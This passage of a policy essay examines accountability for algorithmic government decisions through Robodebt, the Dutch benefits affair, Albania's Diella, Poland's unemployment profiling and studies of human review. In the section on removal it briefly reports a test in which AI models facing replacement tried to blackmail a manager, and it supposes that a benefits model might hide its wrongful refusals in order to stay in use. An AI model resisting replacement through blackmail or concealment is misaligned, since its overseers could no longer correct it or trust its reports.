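Ministers do not always accept the role. When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, the education secretary directed England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, and lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the results unfairly benefited pupils at private schools. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, suggesting that the model had escaped its makers' control, although it had largely produced the distribution the education secretary asked for.

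Someone who answers for a decision without being at fault may also give an empty answer. A minister who tells Parliament "I take full responsibility" but cannot say why the cleaner's claim failed has given the cleaner nothing she can use. Schmitz and Bryson call attributing an agency's conduct to known, elected figures a "useful fiction". Under the usual bargain, civil servants follow orders and procedures they may disagree with, and in return carry little personal blame. The fiction is useful only as long as those civil servants can tell the minister what happened.

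### Four true answers

Suppose the cleaner's claim failed because a supplier's program merged her record with that of a namesake who earns more. The program treats two records as belonging to one person if the names and birth dates are similar enough. The tribunal asks why this happened. The caseworker says the screen showed an income of A$3,000 and gave no source. The agency's project manager says the supplier recommended the similarity threshold. The supplier says the agency approved the threshold and had asked for a program that would miss as few undeclared earnings as possible. The minister had promised decisions within five days and left the details to the agency.

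Even if all four answers are true, the tribunal still does not know why nobody checked doubtful matches before refusing people. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, with more people involved. An agency can reduce it by recording who made each choice and naming one official who must be able to explain how the choices fit together.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that agencies usually look for accountability too late. They place a person at the end to review outputs, although the important judgements came earlier, when somebody chose the objective and the data. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as a failure to decide openly how much fairness to give up for efficiency. This distinction helps determine whom to call to account. An auditor can ask the project manager how often the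 matching program mistakes one person for another, while Parliament should ask the minister whether faster decisions were worth the mistakes.

Santoro's main example is an imaginary city whose software sets its own intermediate goals for policing, electricity prices and repairs. Resources gradually move to neighbourhoods that already do well, and no official can fully explain why. Under the proposed remedy, a supplier would have to demonstrate the limits built into its product before an agency awarded it a contract. Few governments run such an integrated system yet, but the remedy also suits simpler ones.

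Governments depend on suppliers for many of their AI systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which American agencies gave this information. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find the faults. A forum can question a minister about a bought system, but the minister may have no right to see how it works. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had this problem with COMPAS. An agency can avoid the problem with a contract that requires the supplier to hand over records and send a witness when a court or auditor asks.

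The public does not seem to excuse an agency because its software made the decision. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* describes a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, comparing reactions to discrimination by an algorithm and by a human. Participants held public organisations just as responsible in both cases, but assigned them more responsibility for algorithms developed in-house than for those built by an outside developer. An agency that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a bad incentive to buy a system it understands less well, though survey answers may not predict how voters would react to a real scandal.

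### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the system's reputation. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

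In government, the person nearest to the failure is usually a caseworker or assessor. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people who answer for a decision should have both room to decide and something to lose, but that a person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose and no room to decide.

Australia's aged-care assessors, who may not change the tool's results, fit this description fairly well. When journalists asked about bad results, the health department said in a statement quoted by The Medical Republic that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first. The department did not explicitly blame anyone. The publication asked whether it was blaming the assessors, but had received no reply by its deadline.

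Assessors should explain their own answers. But if the answers are right and the classification is still absurd, only the people who wrote the scoring rules and those who removed the override can explain it. The older person's family is still likely to complain to the assessor first, because the assessor is the only person they have met.

### Whether a system could answer for itself

If so many people can give partial answers, a tribunal might prefer to question the system. A human witness can give an account on request, is obliged to give it, and has something at stake if it is false or inadequate. A person usually meets all three conditions, but a machine may meet some without the others.

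Current systems can produce accounts of decisions. A language model with access to the cleaner's file could answer a panel's questions at length, and it would still be available after the official who handled her claim had left. Its account might be false, as the experiments with hints showed, but the panel would not have to take it on trust. It could ask the agency to rerun the case without the caseworker's note and see whether the decision changes.

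It is harder to place an obligation on an AI system than on an official. If the agency instructs the model not to discuss the matching threshold, the model will probably comply, and the agency can replace it the day before the hearing. An agency can pressure an official too, but the official has a legal duty to tell the tribunal the truth and can refuse. Tribunals also ask what will happen next, and while a model can write that the agency will recheck every doubtful match, only the agency can do the rechecking.

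*Accountability in artificial intelligence* defines accountability as answerability, which requires recognition of authority, interrogation and limits on power. A panel can interrogate a model, and an agency can limit what the model can do. A party recognises a tribunal's authority only if it treats the tribunal's demands as binding, even against the wishes of its own employer, rather than merely replying politely.

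The law could try to make an AI system answerable by treating it as a legal person. It already binds companies, which have no feelings, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. But legal duties work on companies because directors act for them and owners lose money when courts fine them. If the law made a benefits program a person, somebody would still have to pay its fines and carry out its promises, and a sensible tribunal would want to question whoever did.

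Schmitz and Bryson's main argument is that an agent must have something at stake to be held accountable. People dislike losing their liberty, status or income, and nobody can turn that dislike off. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they or its operators can just as easily remove that response. The argument has the advantage of not depending on whether machines are conscious, which there is no agreed way to determine.

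Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents could be accountable without being responsible, with penalties such as modification, disconnection and deletion. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these penalties are ordinary maintenance, and compare them to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible. They would also reject a system with motives that no one could alter. Officials can keep one another in check because they are roughly equal in power, but a system that operators can copy and expand at will is not their equal. On Schmitz and Bryson's view, a system without lasting fears cannot be the one held to account, though how much an agent needs to fear a sanction is a separate question.

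Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly assign it to a machine. If the public accepts that the algorithm was at fault, it has less reason to ask who approved it. Johnson encouraged pupils to make that mistake when he blamed a "mutant algorithm", and a chatbot that apologises in the first person for a refused claim might encourage it more effectively.

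### If algorithms owe us nothing

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, uses a similar difference between people and machines to question a standard objection to rule by algorithm, or "algocracy". The philosopher John Danaher had argued that such rule is illegitimate because its decisions are opaque to the people it governs. Volkov replies that opacity is objectionable only for its consequences, and makes government illegitimate when it results in rulers breaching their obligations to the public or violating its rights. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards we use for human rulers do not apply to them with quite the same force.

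A minister who refuses to explain a new tax fails in a duty to the people who must pay it. A spreadsheet that calculates the tax also gives no explanation, but it has not wronged anyone. If an algorithm is more like the spreadsheet, calling it a secretive ruler is a mistake. Volkov concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need a better argument, not that such rule would be legitimate.

This is a fair point against critics who treat software as a bad official, but it is a much weaker defence for an agency that wants to use software. The people who buy the spreadsheet and send out the tax bills owe the explanation, and they still owe it when they give the work to a machine. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that, because machines cannot carry obligations, an agency must be able to trace everything it does to people who can, and through them to elected representatives. In their view, officials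 must also be able to verify the system's work, and the agency should use AI only where doing so weakens neither its faithfulness to legislation nor its long-term stability.

The two positions conflict less in a benefits agency than in theory. Volkov is discussing a political system that an algorithm oversees, whereas the agency still has a minister above it. If no people were left above the algorithm, Schmitz and Bryson's lines of responsibility would not end with a person. Many readers will think that is reason enough to reject such a system. Volkov would presumably ask them who had broken a duty, and the most likely answer is the people who set the system up.

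### Knowing that a system was used

A forum cannot question anyone about a system it does not know exists. If the tribunal does not know that a program merged the cleaner's record with her namesake's, it will ask her for payslips, correct her income and close the case, and the program will go on merging other people's records. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Several governments now publish registers or inventories of their systems, with mixed results.

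| Country | What agencies publish | Recent figures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Information about how they make decisions, under freedom of information law | 4 of 23 agencies with power to automate decisions disclosed that they do so | No central register of automated decisions |
| United Kingdom | A standard record for each algorithmic tool | 125 records | The 2025 target left out departments' associated public bodies |
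| United States | A yearly inventory of AI uses | About 3,600 uses, 445 of them "high-impact" | Defence and intelligence uses, and much of the required information on risk |

The Australian figure comes from *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by the country's information regulator, the OAIC. In October 2025 its staff searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, much as a member of the public might. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions: the tax office, Services Australia, the veterans' affairs department and the health department. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it in the information they must publish. None of the 23 had published a policy on it.

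Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) describes automated decisions as being in use across at least 23 agencies, but the regulator counted agencies with permission to automate, and some may never have used it. Of the 19 agencies that had not disclosed automated decisions, the regulator found outside evidence of use for only two. It could not tell whether the other 17 used automation, so it would be wrong to conclude that all 19 were hiding something. The problem is that outsiders cannot distinguish an agency that does not automate from one that does so without disclosing it.

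Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or told readers little of value. One statement in the review was accurate but misleading. A regulatory agency said on its website that it did not use AI in compliance or decisions without human oversight, but it used automation to calculate the fees it charged through its online portal. Simple arithmetic is not AI, so a reader looking for automated decisions would have learned nothing from the statement.

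Australia's freedom of information law gives agencies a reason to publish their rules and practices. If an agency fails to publish one, it must not let that rule or practice harm a person who could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. The OAIC intends to state in its guidelines that agencies must publish information about their use of automated decisions. Someone who lost a benefit because of an unpublished matching rule might then have a stronger argument, though they would first have to discover the rule.

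Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in 2021, is a template on which public bodies describe a tool and how it affects decisions. It was voluntary at first, and few bodies took part. According to Computer Weekly, only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied, and there were seven records in March 2024. The standard became mandatory for central government that year, and Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025. The total has since reached 125.

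Requiring departments to publish records evidently worked better than encouraging them to, but nobody outside government can say what share of tools the 125 records cover. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by that March. A department could therefore have met the target without publishing records for tools it had overlooked or had introduced after March. The target also excluded arm's-length bodies, the separate public organisations that do much of government's work.

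The American inventory is the largest of these lists. The number of reported uses rose by 69% in 2025, but part of the increase came from a change in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA's count went from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects. Agencies are supposed to provide details of testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, which are those that affect people's rights or safety. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation.

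A system counts as high-impact only if its output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Under the Biden administration, it was enough for the output to control or significantly influence the outcome. The change matters most for systems that advise or select. A judge who considers a risk score alongside a defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge could say that the score was not the principal basis for the sentence, even if the score added a year. Agencies reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, and many explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

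Registers mainly help journalists, auditors and lawyers, who can use them to link one person's complaint to a system that affects thousands. The cleaner is unlikely to search a government website for the program that refused her, so she needs to hear about it in the decision letter. France has required this kind of notice since its Digital Republic Act of 2016, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Chaney's bill would give Australians both notice and a public register overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian duty requires privacy policies to disclose the use of personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The cleaner could then learn from a privacy policy that the agency automates some decisions, but not whether hers was one of them.

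## Removal, sanction and repair

If the Adelaide cleaner finds out that a program merged her record with a namesake's, the tribunal can restore her benefit, but somebody else has to decide what happens to the program. An agency can discipline or dismiss an official who makes serious mistakes, and dismissal does more than stop the official from working. Switching off a program is not fully equivalent, although it looks easier because a program has no employment rights and will not appeal.

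### What removal achieves

Removing an official prevents further harm from that person. It may deter colleagues who want to keep their own jobs, and it expresses a judgement that the conduct was unacceptable. It also returns the power to whoever conferred it, who can then appoint someone else.

Switching off a program stops the harm more thoroughly than dismissing a caseworker does, because the caseworker may have taught bad habits to colleagues. An agency can disable every copy of a program in an afternoon. The program's past decisions still stand, however. If the matching program refused payments to 3,000 people last year, they remain unpaid after the agency turns it off.

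Deterrence is harder to achieve. The system would have to prefer staying in use, understand which conduct put that at risk, and change its conduct for that reason. Robodebt's averaging software could do none of this. Language models can respond to the prospect of being replaced, but not always as an agency would want. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put models from several developers in a simulated company, where emails revealed that a manager planned to replace them. Some tried to blackmail the manager over an affair. The test was artificial and the models have since been superseded, but a benefits model that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to conceal its wrongful refusals as well as to avoid them. Officials have the same temptation, but an official can usually hide only their own cases.

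Even if Schmitz and Bryson are right that accountability requires having something at stake, removing an AI system that has nothing at stake can still deter people. A supplier that loses a large contract has a strong reason to test its next product properly, and so does the manager who recommended the system. This works only if those people lose something when the system is removed. If the agency pays the same supplier to build the replacement, the supplier may even gain from having built a bad system.

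Switching off a program also does little to show whether anyone did wrong, because agencies often retire software for routine reasons, such as an expired licence. The public can't tell whether a program was withdrawn because it wrongly refused thousands of people or because it was old. A court or parliamentary committee would have to state publicly what went wrong, and it would make sense for it to criticise the people who chose the program. Criticising the system itself would have a point only if the system could understand the criticism as a judgement on its own conduct and care about that judgement.

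Switching off an AI system gives an agency back its power in practice only if the agency can do the work without it. A minister who dismisses an official can appoint another the next day, but an agency that switches off its only means of deciding claims may have nobody who can decide them, even though it has regained the legal power to do so.

### Retraining as discipline

Managers rarely dismiss an official for a first mistake. They may reprimand or retrain the person, or take them off difficult work. Engineers can do roughly the same with a model by retraining it on corrected cases, changing its instructions, or limiting it to simple claims.

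Retraining can reduce errors in every office at once, and it does not require the system to accept that it did anything wrong. But it is difficult to know how far the correction extends. An official reprimanded for ignoring a doctor's letter will probably realise that she should also read letters from schools and social workers, whereas engineers who retrain a model on 500 cases with doctors' letters have to test separately whether it takes account of these other letters.

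Replacing a version can also make its past decisions harder to review. Suppose version 3 refused the cleaner's claim and the supplier installs version 4 before her hearing. The agency can truthfully tell the tribunal that it no longer uses the program that refused her claim, but nobody can rerun her case unless the agency has kept version 3. A new version number can also give a model a clean record even if most of the model is unchanged, whereas an official's disciplinary record normally follows them to their next post. Agencies would need to keep retired versions and a single history of complaints covering every version. The dossiers Caputo proposes would partly meet this need.

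### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of "virtual minister" to Diella, a chatbot on the government's e-Albania services portal, and promised that public tenders would become incorruptible.

President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and Article 2 made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later Begaj appointed the rest of the cabinet, without Diella. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Diella had therefore not been appointed to any office. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that when Diella addressed parliament on 18 September, Rama gave the avatar part of his own speaking time, arguing that the decree had made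 him responsible for it.

Albania's parliament could not vote Diella out, just as it cannot vote out an individual human minister. It can replace the prime minister by electing another, or pass a law on how the government may use AI. Rama's Socialist Party has a secure majority, so neither was likely. Rama could presumably switch Diella off at any time.

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party instead asked the Constitutional Court to strike out Article 2 and a sentence of the later decree, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in law. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. In the announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the Court said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that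 using AI cannot change who is accountable for them. But it found that it could not review the decrees. The disputed wording affected only the prime minister, so it was not a general rule the Court could examine. The MPs were not party to a dispute between state bodies, and there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility the Court could check.

The Court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court described the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public tenders. The rules on who may be a minister and which other jobs a minister may hold therefore did not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

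The majority was surely right about what Diella is, but the result is odd. Eligibility rules exist to keep unsuitable people out of government, yet they did not apply to Diella because it was so far from eligible. The government kept the title, and its opponents had nowhere to contest it. The Loop's *Albania's AI minister* warned that the avatar would absolve human politicians of responsibility for its choices. The Court's statement is useful here because it would make it hard for Rama to argue that a bad tender was legally Diella's doing, whatever voters might believe.

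Human officials in the same government have had more to lose than Diella. A special anti-corruption court suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, from both her government posts. Euronews Albania reported that the Constitutional Court split four to four on the government's appeal, which left the suspension in force. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reported that prosecutors also had the two heads of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest, on suspicion of steering contracts to friendly companies. Suspension and house arrest don't establish guilt, but they stop a person from exercising power while a court finds out what happened, and they are a hardship for that person.

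Diella has had little power to take away. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that it made real decisions, and a year later the use of AI in procurement was still a plan. The government's Media and Information Agency, in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gave the target as autumn of the following year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, dated 7 October 2026, gave it as that same autumn. In November Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in the new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. If the system starts choosing who wins contracts, removing it will be more serious than switching off a chatbot.

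### Why a system can be harder to remove than a person

Agencies usually automate because they have more work than their staff can do, which makes it hard to go back. Australia's disability insurance agency would need 55,000 hours of staff time for each day's claims, which is more than 7,300 people working seven and a half hours a day on nothing else.

Even a short interruption creates a backlog that takes a long time to clear. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a day and uses a program to decide them all, while staff could decide only 2,000 without it. If the agency switches the program off for 30 working days, 240,000 claims pile up. If the repaired program can then decide 12,000 a day and new claims keep arriving at the same rate, clearing the backlog takes another 120 working days. Managers who know this will be tempted to leave a faulty program running, particularly if its victims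 complain less than people waiting for a decision.

A program becomes harder to withdraw as experienced caseworkers leave and their replacements learn to operate it instead of applying the legislation. After its staff losses, the IRS has fewer people who could say what would break if it withdrew a model. Withdrawal may also disrupt other systems that depend on the program's output, such as a housing authority that sets rents using a benefit agency's income figures. The law can be an obstacle too. Australia's aged-care assessors have no legal authority to replace the assessment tool's result, so withdrawing the tool would require new rules on who decides.

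Leaving a contract can be expensive, as Indiana found. In December 2006 the state hired IBM to modernise and run much of its welfare administration under a ten-year contract worth about US$1.3 billion, and many state caseworkers moved to a private subcontractor. After complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals, Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009. The state kept parts of the new system and added more face-to-face help from caseworkers, rather than returning to the old system. Indiana and IBM then sued each other. In 2017 a court awarded the state US$128 million in damages, minus nearly US$50 million that it owed IBM. The state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2019, almost ten years after the cancellation.

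Canada's Phoenix system, which pays federal employees rather than deciding benefit claims, shows the effect of losing skilled staff. To prepare for it, the government cut about 1,200 pay advisers across 46 departments and replaced them with a much smaller central office. Phoenix went live in 2016 and was supposed to save C$70 million a year, but by mid-2017 unresolved pay errors exceeded C$500 million. The government announced in 2018 that it would move to another system, yet Phoenix was still paying staff seven years later, in 2025. An official whom the government had publicly decided to replace would normally be gone much sooner.

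Agencies can make an AI system easier to remove if they plan for removal before signing the contract. They can insist on owning their data in a form that another supplier can use, and have staff decide a small random share of cases by hand so that they still know how. Both measures cost money every year and have no visible benefit unless the system fails, so they are easy to cut.

### Ministers and officials after two scandals

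Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 over the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee had published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the courts. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as Labour Party leader the day before the cabinet resigned. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, had resigned in 2019.

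The cabinet's collective resignation was a clear judgement and returned power to the voters, but an election was due in March anyway, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party again won the most seats, and in January 2022 he formed a new government with the same four parties. The resignation still had meaning, since voters are entitled to reappoint someone after hearing the criticism. But because the cabinet resigned together, it remained unclear how much each member had contributed to the failure. Prosecutors also declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, so the officials who ran the system faced no trial.

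In Australia, no minister resigned over Robodebt while it was running. The Coalition lost the 2022 election, in which Robodebt was one issue among many, and individual consequences came later. A public service inquiry into people referred by the Royal Commission and others ended in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotion, but the inquiry could not impose these on people who had already left.

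The National Anti-Corruption Commission moved more slowly. In June 2024 it decided not to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner should have stayed out of that decision entirely because of a connection with one of the six. After an independent reconsideration, the commission announced in February 2025 that it would investigate after all, in what became Operation Myrtleford. The commission can make findings of corrupt conduct and send evidence to prosecutors, but cannot punish anyone itself.

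Officials can suffer consequences that a program can't, but often they don't. The government stopped Robodebt's income averaging in November 2019, and the public service inquiry took almost five more years to reach its findings. A fair comparison between officials and software uses this record rather than an ideal in which every guilty official promptly loses their job. The process was slow, but it made officials explain under oath what they had known, with their careers and reputations at risk.

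### What Robodebt's victims received

The Federal Court approved a first settlement of the class action in June 2021. It added about A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. An even split among the roughly 433,000 people affected would give each about A$260.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what ministers and officials had known. In September 2024 the lawyers for the class action, Gordon Legal, began an appeal known as the Knox case, and a year later the government agreed to a second settlement. The settlement covers a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which broadly requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In 2026 Parliament passed a law to facilitate the Knox class action.

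| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money taken for unlawful debts | about A$751 million |
| First settlement (2021) | about A$112 million |
| Additional compensation (2026) | A$475 million |
| Running the second settlement | up to A$60 million |
| Applicants' legal costs | A$13.5 million |

The last three amounts make up the A$548.5 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). SBS reported Gordon Legal's estimate that total financial redress would exceed A$2.4 billion. Most of that must be the A$1.76 billion in debts that the government refunded or cancelled, which people had never owed.

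Justice Beach (2026) approved the second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and said that no amount of money could make up for the suffering. He said this at a hearing about a settlement that both sides supported, and there was no trial at which particular ministers had to defend themselves. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral", a criticism that was easier to make because her political opponents had run it.

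The settlement also includes some people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because a relative died in connection with a Robodebt debt. This category does not cover a bereaved parent without such a diagnosis.

To receive any of the new money, victims again had to take the first step and register by 6 March 2026, with late registrations accepted until 15 May. A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that funded the litigation, and anything left over returns to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments. People who asked for an individual assessment will start to receive money in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

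### Paying without finding fault

A government can compensate people much faster if it does not have to establish who was at fault. New Zealand has compensated accident victims this way since the 1970s. In the benefits affair, the Dutch government did not make parents prove which official had wronged them. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but deciding who qualified still took years.

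Compensation without fault suits the responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame for the harm. A person wrongly refused a benefit still has to pay rent, whether or not the error was foreseeable. Officials may also admit mistakes sooner if doing so does not expose them to a lawsuit.

An agency may come to treat harm as an ordinary running cost. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 6,000 people a year, and the agency restores their benefits and pays each another A$1,000, or A$6 million in total. If the model saves A$40 million in salaries, the agency has little financial reason to improve it, and taxpayers fund the compensation, including the people it refused. This might be acceptable if caseworkers would have made even more mistakes. It is much harder to accept if the agency could have prevented most of the refusals by checking doubtful matches, and the payments alone do not show which is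 true.

Robodebt's first settlement came fairly close to compensation without fault, since it paid people without resolving what ministers and officials had known. The later settlement added more than four times as much and rested partly on the Royal Commission's evidence. Establishing fault therefore brought the victims money as well as an account of what happened. A quick payment does not have to prevent this if people can accept it without giving up their other claims. Under the first settlement, in 2021, the victims had released the Commonwealth from further claims, so Beach had to set that settlement aside before he could approve the new one.

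## Human review and the power to override

Compensation reaches people only after a system has harmed them. To prevent the harm, people usually propose that the system recommend and a person decide. An official with legal authority then makes each decision, can explain it, has to answer questions about it and can lose the job over it, so a human still seems to meet everything expected of an office-holder. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this arrangement as the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

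Having an official review an AI system's decisions, with the power to override them, is sensible if the official really decides. An official who only signs gives the public someone to blame, but there is still no person making the decision.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program recommends refusing the Adelaide cleaner's claim and sends the file to an official. To catch the mistake about her bus fares, the official needs time to open the payslips. If checking them takes ten minutes and the agency expects 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the official has seven and a half minutes for each file and will skip some checks.

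The official also needs to know what the recommendation is based on, which Dutch staff reviewing flagged childcare claims did not know. The official must also be competent, which includes knowing the benefit rules and the mistakes this program tends to make. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists the necessary expertise among the conditions for oversight. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) makes competence and authority part of the definition of human intervention, so someone who cannot change the output is not intervening.

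Authority here means the legal and practical power to replace the system's output with a different decision. Australia's aged-care assessors lack the legal power. Officials elsewhere often have it, but using it may require them to write a justification or ask a supervisor, while accepting the recommendation takes one click. Overriding the system is also riskier for the official. If they approve a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent, they are alone in that mistake, whereas they share the mistake of following a wrong recommendation with everyone else who followed the program.

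### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, job centres across Poland used a program to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The program recommended a profile, and a counsellor made the final choice.

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a simple scoring system. Counsellors worked through 24 questions, eight of which the computer answered from registration records. Each answer added between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. Registering mainly to get health insurance added 4 points, and thinking that the job centre should find you work added 7. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Every woman got one point for being a woman, so a man with 59 points stayed in the second profile while a woman who gave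 identical answers went into the third.

That single point could determine what help a person received. People in the second profile could apply for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could not use any of the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance with no duty to look for work.

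Counsellors in the Polish system rarely changed the result. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* repeats a widely cited figure that they questioned less than 1% of recommendations. Later research found that they corrected just under 4%. It is unclear from the sources which figure is right, and the rate may have changed over the five years, but on either figure counsellors accepted at least 96% of recommendations.

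A high acceptance rate alone does not show that reviewers were careless, because a good tool would also need few corrections. But there was no reason to think that this tool identified people's needs accurately. Officials had set the formula to place about 60% of the unemployed in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. They tested versions of the formula until the shares matched the targets, without checking whether the profiles fit anyone's needs or chances of finding work. A counsellor who accepted a profile was therefore mostly carrying out a decision about how to divide the budget.

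Working conditions made independent judgement difficult. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most took no more than four minutes. Counsellors had to justify a profile only if it differed from the program's, which made agreeing easier. Some also benefited from the results. One said it was "a big plus" that people in the third profile took up so little of her time. Nobody could appeal against a profile, and the unemployed person could not correct a wrongly ticked answer because only the counsellor could see the screen.

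The correction rate does not capture another kind of discretion, though. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed reasons for difficulty finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client, reasoning that employers would prefer someone with an address. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to what the unemployed person wanted, while for many others the computer was the ultimate decision-maker. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their daily work. Staff still followed it, or entered answers that would produce the profile they had in mind. Choosing answers this way may have helped some people, but it left no record that a court or auditor could examine.

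*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on human oversight has focused too much on the reviewer's psychology. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also determine whether frontline staff can supervise a program. The Polish evidence supports this, since having only five minutes would have constrained even a counsellor with no cognitive biases.

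Human review did not end the system either. The government withdrew it in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the constitution required the personal data the system used to be specified in a statute, not a ministerial regulation.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is harder to demonstrate in experiments than many people assume. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that asked people to make a decision about teachers. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

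The second experiment, with 904 people, got the same result but also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction, regardless of its source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is a problem for the standard proposal, because a reviewer who rejects doubtful predictions about some people and accepts them about others can make the process discriminatory even when the program is even-handed.

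The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade.

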